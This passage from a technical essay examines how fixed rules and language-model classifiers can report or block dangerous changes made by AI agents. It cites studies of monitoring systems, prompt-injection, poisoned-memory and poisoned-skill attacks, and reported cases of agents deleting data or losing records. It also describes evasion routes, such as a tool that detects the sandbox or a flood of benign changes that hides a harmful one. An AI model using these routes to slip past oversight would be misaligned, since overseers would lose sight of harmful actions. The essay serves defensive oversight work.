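- An agent reads a stored secret to fix a service, or reads it to break into other systems. The commands can be identical to the last character.
- An agent installs a popular package, or installs one with a nearly identical name that runs an attacker's code. The package's behaviour differs.

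A report can make most of these pairs easier to tell apart by printing the right fields, such as the destination, the path, the number of rows or the full package name. Several of the pairs are indistinguishable only when a rule checks the tool and ignores the rest of the request. A stolen secret can't be distinguished from legitimate use even with the full request, so the reader has to know why the agent needed the secret. The person who set the task may know this at a glance, but a colleague who receives the report the next morning may not.

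The second pair is also a reason not to exempt approved destinations, a common way of reducing noise. A tagger that skips uploads to the company's own storage will miss the stolen secrets.

### Rules that read effects instead of commands

Rules miss a hidden effect if nothing in the text matches them. Wu and colleagues measured this problem in October 2026 with CAPER, their check that runs each command in a sealed container and shows a language model what changed. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

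The researchers drew 102 tasks with hidden harm from 13 small projects. In each task, the requested tool also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The researchers packaged the tool as a readable script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a safe twin that has the same request, command and project files and differs only in the code inside the tool.

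| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

CARE made almost no difference, and it blocked harmful commands and their safe counterparts at the same rate. Auto mode, again with an OpenAI model as its classifier, did the same. Neither could distinguish the two groups, because neither had information about what the tool would do. `./tool` matches none of CARE's patterns for dangerous commands, and adding more patterns like these would not help.

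These tasks were designed to be hard for a checker that reads commands. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the harm was often visible in the command. Without approval, 19.7% of those tasks ended in harm, compared with 15.0% with CARE, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER. Each system ran each task only once, so small differences between them mean little.

Wu and colleagues also tried having a model predict a command's effects by reading the files it would run. This prevented harm at least as well as observation did, with 3.9% of tasks ending in harm. But the approving model then treated nearly everything it couldn't check as suspect and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, including every one packaged as a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. Observed effects let the approving model tell which commands were actually harmful, and it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

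Coverage therefore depends on the data a rule is applied to as well as the pattern it matches. A rule such as "tag any deletion in the source folder" can't detect a deletion from the command `./tool`, but it can from a log of file changes. Many commands can have the same effect, so one rule about the effect can replace a long list of rules about commands. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues removed the part of CARE that works out which files a command affects, the share of dangerous commands it caught fell from 75.9% to 52.7%.

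A malicious tool might detect CAPER's sealed container and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it. A must-report tagger that reads effects from a log avoids this limitation because the log records what happened in the real system. If the cloud host's log doesn't cover files inside a server, the tagger needs a record of file changes from the server itself.

A rule on deletions would miss files that are overwritten. In half of the 102 tasks, the tool kept the file and replaced its contents with a stub such as `// removed`, which looks like an edit in a log of file changes. When Wu and colleagues stopped showing the model what had changed inside each file, harm rose from 3 to 10 tasks among the overwrites and hardly changed among the deletions. A tagger could look for files that shrink sharply. In one of their examples, a database migration secretly dropped three tables, and the visible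 sign was the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB.

### Saying how much a report leaves out

CAPER can't show its model everything, because a single command often leaves tens of kilobytes of low-level events. Fixed steps reduce these to a short report of lasting file changes, attempts to connect to the network, output that the user would see, and reads of passwords or keys. The target length is 4 KB, and the limit is 8 KB. If the report is too long, CAPER first groups file reads by folder, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarizes the file changes. In the broader benchmark, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.

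However short the report gets, it states how many events of each kind CAPER observed, how many the report includes and how many it omits. It also records whether the command finished or timed out. The model can therefore tell whether nothing else happened or the remaining events were left out for lack of space.

A summary of an agent's work could do the same for untagged changes. In the invented run, the summarizer reported 186 changes to database settings without naming any. A line such as "database settings: 186 changed, 0 shown individually" would have shown a cautious reader where to look, though it would not have revealed the cut in retention.

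Wu and colleagues' experiment also included YoloFS, a system much closer to reporting after the fact. It shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, about half the rate with no approval. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

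These figures are encouraging for reports, because most of the damage was reversible once the agent acted on what it saw. But the outcome also depends heavily on the reader, which here was the same agent that had run the command, and a person might do better or worse. Some harm also can't be undone. On the broader benchmark, which includes leaked passwords, YoloFS did no better than no approval (21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, against 19.7% with no approval).

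### Estimating coverage without a complete list

Calculating recall requires the total number of dangerous changes, which nobody knows in a real system. Several methods can estimate it, and they fail in different cases.

A company can start by going through the cloud host's catalogue of operations, marking each one that could do serious damage, and checking whether a rule covers it. This would find "DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup" even if no agent had ever used it. But "ModifyDBInstance" is a single entry, and a reviewer who reads only names will miss it, as the rule's author did. Reviewers therefore have to check individual settings and their extreme values, which is much more work, and even then they will find only the dangers that the documentation makes clear.

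Past incidents can fill some of that gap. An engineer can rebuild the change records from a published account and run the tagger on them. Rules on deletions and permission grants would tag the PocketOS volume deletion and, if database records are included, Cloudflare's permission change. They would miss Google's blank fields. Three incidents are far too few to give a percentage, but each miss suggests a rule that could be added.

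If the person who writes the rules also chooses the incidents used to test them, familiar incidents will be over-represented. Adegbenro (2026) dealt with the same problem in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, a study of which political events get betting markets. He compiled a fixed list of 131 elections, coups and other events from outside sources before checking which of them had markets. A company could likewise settle its list of incidents before anyone runs the rules. Published incidents will still lean towards failures that people noticed, so silent ones, such as a lost backup, will be too rare.

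An engineer can test the rules against a known total by making, say, 50 dangerous changes in a test account with nothing valuable in it and counting how many the tagger marks. Because the rules are deterministic, repeating a change adds no information, so the 50 have to be as varied as possible. Preferably, someone who hasn't read the rules designs them. Otherwise the miss rate in the test may not hold for other changes, as Yang found when rules that missed 6.1% of one collection missed more than half of another.

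The overlap between two detectors' findings gives an estimate of how much both have missed. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method through its original use, counting wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. The larger the share of the second group that has tags, the smaller the population probably is. Researchers have used the same reasoning to estimate the number of faults in software, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses it for defects that two inspectors find separately.

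For an agent's changes, the two "catches" could be the rules and a language model that reads the same log without seeing the tags. Suppose people check every change that either one flags and discard the false alarms. Of the dangerous changes that remain, the rules flagged 40 and the model flagged 45, including 30 that both flagged.

The model found 30 of the rules' 40, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the dangerous changes, then its 45 are 75% of the total, and the total is 60. In general:

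estimated total = found by rules × found by model ÷ found by both = 40 × 45 ÷ 30 = 60

The estimated recall of the rules is therefore 40 out of 60, or 67%. Together the two detectors found 55 different changes (40 + 45 − 30), which leaves an estimated 5 that both missed. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap between the detectors. If they had 25 changes in common instead of 30, the estimated total would be 72.

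The calculation assumes that the rules and the model detect changes independently, so the model is no more likely to catch a change the rules catch than one they miss. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, warn that this assumption often fails in practice. Here, the rules and the model are likely to catch and miss the same changes, because both can easily detect an administrator policy and neither can detect a change that isn't in the log.

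Suppose an agent also made 20 dangerous changes that neither detector could have found, because it overwrote files on a server where changes aren't logged. The true total is now 80. The three counts stay the same (40 found by the rules, 45 by the model and 30 by both), so the formula still gives 60. The real recall of the rules is 50%, but the error can't be detected from those counts.

Detectors with opposite strengths cause the reverse problem, an overestimate. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) calls this relationship between sources negative dependence, meaning that a unit in one source is less likely to appear in the other. If the rules mostly caught permission grants and the model mostly caught odd settings, they would catch few of the same changes, and the estimated total would be too high.

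A company can make the detectors less likely to miss the same changes by giving them different data. If the rules read the cloud host's log, the second detector could compare copies of the whole system from before and after the run, which would show overwritten files that the log doesn't record. A model that reads the same log with the same list of dangers in its instructions is a poor second detector, because it will tend to miss what the rules miss. Unless the detectors are clearly complementary, it is safer to treat the 60 as a minimum and the 67% as the best recall the rules are likely to have.

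## When the must-report list grows too long to read

A must-report rule can tag some harmless changes as long as somebody still reads the list. Expanding the rules to catch more changes makes the list harder to keep up with. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules that detect attacks on networks, found that when people write rules to match a general feature of an attack, hoping to catch more, those rules create significantly more work for the people who check the alerts.

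### Why most tags are needless

In the invented run, the rules tagged fewer than one harmless change in a hundred, yet 36 of the 40 lines were needless. The reason is the base rate, the share of all changes that are dangerous, which was 5 in 4,000, or 0.125%. Precision depends on it as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × share of harmless changes)

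With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.9%, this gives:

precision = (0.8 × 0.00125) ÷ (0.8 × 0.00125 + 0.009 × 0.99875) = 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 10%

Higher recall would barely improve precision. If the rules had also caught the cut in backup retention, precision would have been 5 out of 41, or 12%. To reach 50% precision at their actual recall, the rules could tag only 4 of the 3,995 harmless changes.

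The same rules also look better or worse depending on what the agent did that night:

| Dangerous changes in 4,000 | Dangerous changes tagged, on average | Needless tags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| 5 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 36 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 0% |

If most runs contain nothing dangerous, a reader will read many lists of harmless changes before reaching a change that matters. Longer runs also produce longer lists. At the same false positive rate, 40,000 changes would produce about 360 needless lines.

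In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that monitors networks for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the problem among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts stop giving them proper attention.

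Real alert systems can be far noisier than the invented run. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly recognized an event that had a legitimate explanation.

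Most needless must-report tags are benign triggers too. For example, the agent really did delete a snapshot, but nobody needed it, and a more accurate pattern for snapshot deletions would still list it. A must-report list with a precision of 10% is a thousand times more precise than security alerts at 0.01%, so fatigue in security centres may be a poor guide to how people read a list of 40 lines. Some medical warnings have a precision closer to 10%. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

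### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check an agent's commands one at a time. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts.

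Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command they saw, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

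The testers' own data wasn't at risk, and people guarding their own database might be more careful. But Claude Code's ordinary users don't seem to check permission prompts closely either. They approve 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, which would partly explain the high approval rate.

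The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they caught a danger, but the rate still suggests that people think harder about one document than about a stream of interruptions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers, supports this. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

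Like a plan, a must-report list arrives once, at a break in the work. But its lines look alike and nearly all are harmless, as in a series of prompts. It is easier to ignore than either, because nothing stops if no one reads it.

### Attention to a list

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested something closer to a must-report list. The participants, recruited mainly through a university, judged alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. They could open the alarms from a table in any order and revisit them, and they had a guide to telling true alarms from false ones. Half the alarms were false for 25 people, and 86% were false for another 26, close to the 90% in the invented run.

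The median participant in both groups caught around 85% of the true alarms. People with the noisier list took 40% longer and escalated many more harmless alarms, so the median precision of their decisions fell from 80% to 33%.

This is the best evidence that people can work through a list in which most items are unnecessary. But the noisier group had a lower average detection rate, 69% against 78%, and the study may have been too small to show whether that difference was real. Participants also had to make a decision on every alarm, while the reader of a report can stop after ten lines.

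They spent an average of 21 seconds on each alarm in the noisier list. At five seconds a line, 40 lines take just over three minutes to read, but at 21 seconds a line they take 14 minutes. A reader who must judge whether each permission grant was justified may well need the longer time.

When people can skip items, length seems to matter more. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them reminders, usually when they opened a patient's record. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. These are correlations,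 and clinicians may have been right to ignore some of the reminders.

Code review shows a similar pattern. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that each extra file in a proposed change reduces a given file's odds of getting any comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten extra files reduce the odds by about 60%. In *First Come First Served* (2022), developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when it was in the file shown last.

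Careful readers may become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Habituation also isn't inevitable. Ancker and colleagues found no decline over time in the response to six newly introduced reminders.

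Readers may also overlook a serious change because such changes are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a well-established finding from visual search, that people miss targets much more often when targets are rare. The effect is hard to reduce, and trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too. Reading thirty harmless lists may have a similar effect on a person reading the next one, although checking a line about an administrator policy is a different task from finding a weapon in an X-ray.

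### 474 deletions, correctly counted

Even careful readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate list. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a first-hand account from August 2026, describes an agent that cleaned up a folder of personal notes by copying their bookmarks into one table and deleting 474 files. In its report, the agent explained what the files had contained and which ones it had kept.

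The owner checked the report by counting the deletions in the version history, opening four of the files the agent had kept, and comparing about eight rows of the new table with the original notes. Everything he checked matched. That night, a separately written program found 196 links missing from the table. The agent's program had copied only the first link from each note, and 90 of the notes had more than one. The table grew from 723 rows to 919. He could recover the links only because the version history still held the deleted files.

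Checking more rows of the same kind would not have revealed the missing links, because those rows came from notes with a single link, which the faulty program handled correctly. The missing links also have no rows to sample. The check has to start from the original notes and look for each link in the new table.

A must-report rule on deletions would have correctly tagged all 474, but a tag shows only that something was deleted, not whether the important data survived elsewhere. When a deletion follows a move or conversion, the report therefore needs to include the result of comparing the old and new data, or state that nobody compared them. It should also state whether a recoverable copy exists and until when.

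Comparing totals can miss lost details. The owner later built a small exercise with five fictional notes. One of its deliberately faulty outputs had the right number of rows, links and retained notes but left out an instruction about which entrance to use in the rain.

### Grouping like changes

The simplest way to shorten a list is to merge similar lines and print a count. Suppose 24 of the 30 test-environment lines in the invented run recorded deletions of scratch snapshots. Replacing them with one line, "24 test snapshots deleted, 1 to 3 GB each", would cut the list from 40 lines to 17.

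A fixed rule should group the records, combining only those with the same operation, environment and kind of value. This keeps a port opened to one office separate from a port opened to the whole internet. Printing each group's smallest and largest values also helps, because a 240 GB snapshot among scratch files would stand out.

Grouping can still hide an item whose name would have alarmed somebody. A colleague might recognize "orders-march" in a list, but a count of 24 wouldn't show it. Readers should therefore be able to get from the grouped line to the full list of names, and the completeness check has to count every record in the group. Grouping also doesn't help with a loss like the one in the notes folder, where "474 files deleted" would have been correct.

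Dropping repeats is riskier than grouping them. Hospitals have long had must-report lists of laboratory results so abnormal that staff must tell the ward. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* (Wongkrajang, Leelanuwatkul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large Thai hospital where staff telephone the ward and the person who answers repeats the value back. The list covered 2,722 of 253,537 results (1.1%) in January 2018, about the same share as the 40 tagged changes in 4,000.

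The hospital reported critical glucose and potassium results every time, but most other results only the first time they became critical. Of the 852 critical results that nobody phoned through, 685 followed an earlier critical value. Software released the other 167 without a manual check, a process called autoverification. A second low haemoglobin reading may only confirm what the ward already knows, or it may mean the patient is still bleeding.

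An agent's repeated changes are safe to merge only if the account, operation, target and values are all the same. An administrator grant to a second account is a new danger, even though it looks like the first grant.

### Putting the most serious changes first

Severity levels reorder the list without removing anything from it. In the invented run, the four changes tagged as dangerous were all among the ten rated high, so a reader who stopped after ten lines would have seen them. Reviewers do much worse with the last file, so order matters even for a list of moderate length.

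Severity levels have to match the actual risk, though. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software had rated "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable and the ratings too high. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the alerts. An organization can look for the same problem in its own rules by counting how many top-severity lines each one produces.

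Other fixed signals can improve the order. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of ranking security alerts in eight datasets. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than random order. Ranking by severity alone scored 0.72 on average and varied widely between datasets. A weighted combination scored 0.92 by adding how many alerts had occurred close together, how many different rules had matched, how rare the alert was, and how irregular its timing was.

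Signals such as rarity and the number of nearby alerts can rank the list without a language model, but they are better suited to finding attacks than accidents. An attacker often triggers several different rules on one machine within an hour, while an agent may do all its damage with one request. The request's rarity would move it up the list, but having few alerts nearby could put it below a batch of 400 harmless deletions.

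### Leaving out whole categories

Limiting the rules to production would shorten the invented list more than any other remedy. It would remove 30 needless lines and no dangerous ones, leaving 10 lines with a precision of 40%. It works this well only because every dangerous change in the example was in production and the inventory was labeled correctly. On a real list, the limit could hide a dangerous change, such as a new access key that was created in a test environment but also opens production systems.

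Exemptions like this tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of attack-detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't raise an alarm. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted as long even when the rule was the only one for a given attack technique.

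Many of these exclusions may still be correct, but they remove the false alarms that prompt somebody to look at a rule. An organization that excludes test environments could give each exclusion an expiry date and print the number of changes it suppressed, so that readers can see a jump from 30 to 3,000.

A fixed rule can drop requested changes from the list only if the user named the targets in advance, such as 24 particular snapshots. A request to "clean up the old snapshots" leaves the agent to decide which ones are old. The owner of the notes had asked for the cleanup, so a report that left out requested changes might not have mentioned the 474 deletions. Listing requested changes separately, under the exact wording of the request, is safer because a reader can skip them and a colleague can still find them.

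### Capping the length

A cap limits the list to, say, 40 lines. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a reason to set one. In its simulations, a reviewer tires as more actions arrive, so a policy that sends the reviewer more of them can be less safe. The results come from a model of fatigue rather than tests on people, so they don't show where to set the limit for a real reader.

A capped list should state what it omits, much as CAPER's short reports do. For a run of 40,000 changes, the last line might read, "This list shows 40 of 364 tagged changes. It omits 290 snapshot deletions and 34 new firewall groups, all in testing." The reader can then ask for the rest or decide that 290 deletions are too many for the task.

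A cap on the list weakens the guarantee, because the report then has to count every tagged change but not show each one. An agent that makes hundreds of harmless tagged changes, by accident or at an attacker's direction, can also push a dangerous change off the page. Reserving some lines for each of the five classes would stop deletions from crowding out a permission grant, but not from crowding out another deletion. The most severe changes should therefore be exempt from the cap, even if the list then runs past 40 lines.

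## Ways of combining rules with a model's judgment

A third position combines fixed rules, which ensure that the report prints every listed change, with a language model, which can report dangerous changes that nobody listed. The rules set a minimum, called a rule floor, and the model adds anything else the reader may need to see. In the invented run, the report would still print the 40 tagged changes, and the model might also find the cut in backup retention.

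### Four arrangements

The result depends on what else the model may do:

- Add only: the model can tag more changes but can't touch the tags that the rules set.
- Add and reorder: the model also decides which changes come first.
- Add and remove: the model can also cancel tags that it considers needless.
- Leftovers only: the rules settle every change they can, and the model judges the rest.

Suppose a model reads all 4,000 records of the invented run and flags 24. Four of these are dangerous: the cut in backup retention and three of the four dangerous changes that the rules caught. The model misses the fourth, the new access key, because it classifies it as routine. The other 20 flagged records are harmless, and the rules had also tagged 8 of them.

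| Arrangement | Lines in the list | Dangerous changes listed | Needless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 40 | 4 of 5 | 36 |
| Model alone | 24 | 4 of 5 | 20 |
| Add only | 53 | 5 of 5 | 48 |
| Add and reorder | 53 | 5 of 5 | 48 |
| Add and remove | 24 | 4 of 5 | 20 |
| Leftovers only | 40 to 52 | 4 of 5 | 36 to 48 |

With add only, recall can never fall below that of the rules alone, because every change the rules tag stays on the list. Even a model that flags nothing leaves the reader with four of the five dangerous changes. The same reasoning applies to false positives, which can't fall below those of the rules either:

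needless lines = from the rules + from the model − from both = 36 + 20 − 8 = 48

The fewer mistakes the rules and the model share, the closer the combined total is to the sum of their separate totals. The guarantee also covers only what is on the list. A reader may pay less attention to 53 lines than to 40.

If the model can reorder the list as well as add to it, the list contains the same changes, but a reader who stops after ten lines sees only the ones the model put first. If the list has a maximum length, changes ranked too low are left out. It is safer to order changes by the severity levels in the rules and let the model sort only within each level.

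A model that can remove tags as well as add them could cut the 36 needless lines out of 40, but it will print exactly the changes it would have chosen without any rules. The access key is then left out, because the rules no longer require anything to be reported. Removal more than doubled the misses in auto mode, where the second stage cleared flags that the first stage had raised.

The leftovers-only approach saves the most computation. It loses nothing as long as the rules only tag changes as must-report, because the model still sees everything untagged. Rules that clear changes as routine can hide important ones. The table assumes that the company lists "ModifyDBInstance" as a routine operation, so the model never sees the cut in backup retention.

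### What adding a model did for AgentTrust

AgentTrust most directly measures the effect of adding a model to fixed rules. In the first version, from May 2026, Yang accepted every block the rules issued, sent all other actions to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and used the more severe of the two verdicts. In the second version, from June, Yang let the model raise a verdict only when its stated confidence passed a threshold. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 achieved the best result on the larger test.

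| Test and system | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Verdicts exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, rules alone | 2.3% | 5.4% | 95.0% |
| 300 scenarios, DeepSeek asked about every unblocked action | 9.0% | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| 630 scenarios, rules alone (May) | 2.1% | 6.4% | 95.4% |
| 630 scenarios, DeepSeek asked about every unblocked action | 4.8% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 630 scenarios, rules alone (June) | 2.1% | 6.1% | 95.4% |
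| 630 scenarios, Sonnet raising verdicts only when confident | 2.1% | 0.9% | 98.3% |

In the smaller test, combining the rules with DeepSeek nearly added their false positives together. Of 133 harmless actions, the rules flagged 3, DeepSeek flagged 10, and the combination flagged 12. Many of DeepSeek's false alarms were for routine but slightly unusual commands, such as copying files to a staging server. Yang blames missing context, such as which environments are for testing. A tagger's inventory could supply some of that context.

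Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0%, or 21 fewer correct verdicts, but this drop would matter less in a report. Nine of the 21 were new false alarms. The other 12 or more were actions that deserved a warning and got a harsher verdict, and a report would list them either way.

In the June test, the rules missed 21 of the 344 dangerous actions and Sonnet alone missed 27, but together they missed only 3. Combining them is worthwhile because they mostly failed on different actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions, compared with 1.1% for Sonnet, so it needs a stricter confidence threshold. Yang set the thresholds by hand, and a company that switches models would have to set its own again.

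The threshold seems worth having even in a report, where a false alarm takes only a few seconds to read. On the 630 scenarios, Sonnet with the threshold raised 5 fewer false alarms than the DeepSeek combination and missed 2 more dangerous actions. At those rates, removing the threshold would add about 106 needless lines to a run like the invented one, and the reader would see one extra dangerous change about every 34 runs. At five seconds a line, that is about five hours of reading for each extra dangerous change the reader sees. The comparison is only suggestive, because it mixes two different models and rests on a handful of actions.

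Both test sets were curated rather than drawn from live traffic, and Yang had already added rules to fix failures on the 630 scenarios. Real logs contain far more plainly harmless changes, so there would probably be fewer than 106 extra lines.

Yang also tried asking DeepSeek only when the rules had issued a warning or requested a review, which kept about 80% of the reduction in misses. This approach would add almost nothing to a report, because a warning from the rules already puts the change on the list.

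### ClawSentry's three tiers

A company can also let a model lower a risk rating under strict conditions. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks agents' actions in three tiers. The first tier applies fixed rules without a model. Some of these rules are enough to settle the rating. For example, a powerful tool acting on a credential file rates as critical, and a plain read of an ordinary project file usually rates as low. If the rules leave doubt, a language model reviews the action using 25 known attack patterns. If doubt remains, a second model investigates the session and its files with read-only tools.

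The reviewing model can raise a risk rating freely, but to lower one it needs a separately checked clearance that applies only to that action and its effect. The model cannot override the rules' hard findings, and if its review fails, the rules' decision remains in force. A must-report system could adopt the same principles, so that if the summarizer failed, the reader would still get the list of must-report changes without the model's additions.

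Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on a 155-case benchmark of attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that agents install. Across five combinations of agent program and model, attacks succeeded in 33.5% to 49.7% of cases without protection, according to the benchmark's published figures. With ClawSentry, they succeeded in 9.09% to 15.03%, but the agents also completed 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points fewer of the legitimate tasks in these poisoned sessions. The agents completed 98.7% of clean tasks with clean skills.

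ClawSentry needed a model to review few actions. In a separate comparison of five reviewing models, its rules handled 8,310 events and made 1,150 requests for model review, or 13.8 for every 100 events. A set of fixed rules that inspected each tool call by itself barely helped. In a 60-case test, attacks succeeded in 58.33% of cases with no defence, 57.14% with those fixed rules and 8.62% with ClawSentry.

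That gap isn't a fair measure of what models add to rules, because ClawSentry also reviews each skill before its first use and keeps a record of the effects it has already denied. In another 60-case test, removing the skill review raised the attack rate from 12.73% to 23.73%, and removing the record raised it to 19.30%. None of the three controlled comparisons kept ClawSentry's own rules and switched off only the models. The attackers also hadn't designed their attacks with ClawSentry's rules in mind.

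The skill review gives some idea of how much a model's additions to the rules' findings depend on which model is used. Its fixed rules produce findings that a model can't erase, and a model then examines unclear packages. In a mixed collection, the review identified all 48 malicious packages with one model and 43 with another. It wrongly rejected 3 or 4 of the 53 clean packages with either model.

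ClawSentry also examines what tools return after an action has run. It can only report at that point, so it sends serious findings to the operator, who can stop the agent. It may also examine later actions more closely. This part is the closest to must-report rules, but Wang and colleagues did not measure its effect separately.

### Rules before the classifier in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a model classifier judges most of the actions that fixed rules leave undecided. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks in which the first match decides, starting with the user's allow, ask and deny rules, followed by automatic approvals and then the classifier. A few actions, such as writes to certain protected files, go to the classifier even when an allow rule matches.

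A rule that requires confirmation before `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder. The classifier can still examine that command because no rule has decided the outcome. But the classifier never sees a command that an allow rule has approved, and Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive option its author didn't foresee.

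Broad allow rules would make this gap very large. According to Anthropic, about 48% of active command-line users in June 2026 had rules that allowed practically any command. Auto mode therefore ignores such rules while it is on. An additional setting suspends nearly every allow rule for shell commands, so the classifier also checks the commands those rules would have allowed, which adds some delay. A must-report system can avoid the problem more simply by having the model also read the records on the routine list. This mainly requires more computation, since nothing has to wait for the model's answer.

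Claude Code also has a category of actions that the classifier is supposed never to approve, whatever the user asked for. By default it covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. But these prohibitions are written in prose, so they work only if the classifier recognizes that an action falls under one. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier. The equivalent for reporting is to have a program tag the action as must-report instead of instructing the summarizer to include it.

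The must-report minimum also depends on who can write exceptions. A developer's personal exception can override some of the blocks an organization has written for the classifier, although the developer can't delete the organization's entries. If teams can write exceptions to must-report rules in the same way, the minimum across the organization is whatever the most permissive team still has to report.

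Claude Code uses the add-only approach for one kind of report, the one a helper agent sends back to the main agent. The classifier reviews the helper's actions and final report before the main agent reads it. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the whole report, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report includes a note to verify the work.

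### Turning a model's findings into rules

A model that finds the cut in backup retention once may miss a similar cut later. If someone writes a rule for such cuts, the tagger will mark them every time.

AgentTrust's second version does this automatically for dangers with a recognizable pattern, which Yang calls distillation. When the model confidently judges an action that no rule had decided, and the danger lies in a fixed piece of text, the program writes a rule for that text. The rule then decides later actions of that kind without the model. For reporting, the consistency this brings matters more than the reduction in model use. Yang simulated the process on 30 streams of 1,500 actions each, using verdicts recorded earlier, and the share of actions that needed the model fell from 50% to 44%. Yang expects a larger reduction on ordinary traffic, because about half of the test actions were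 attacks or cases that depended on intent.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system that runs an agent against attacks and collects the cases where the agent did harm or failed its task. A model decides whether each failure calls for improving the written policy that the agent reads or the fixed rules that check its actions. Another model then rewrites the chosen policy or rules, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested the resulting policies and rules on attacks that HARD hadn't learned from.

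| Share of attacks that succeeded | No added defence | Learned rules | Learned policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different rates for the combined version, such as 6.7% for poisoned memory, but the methods rank in the same order. Learned rules helped least against hidden instructions and most against poisoned memory, where they did about as well as the policy. A policy changes what the agent does, so its success is little evidence of what a tagger could detect afterwards. The weaker results for rules are more relevant, and they suggest that rules learned from failures still have the usual limits of rules.

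### Checking a proposed rule

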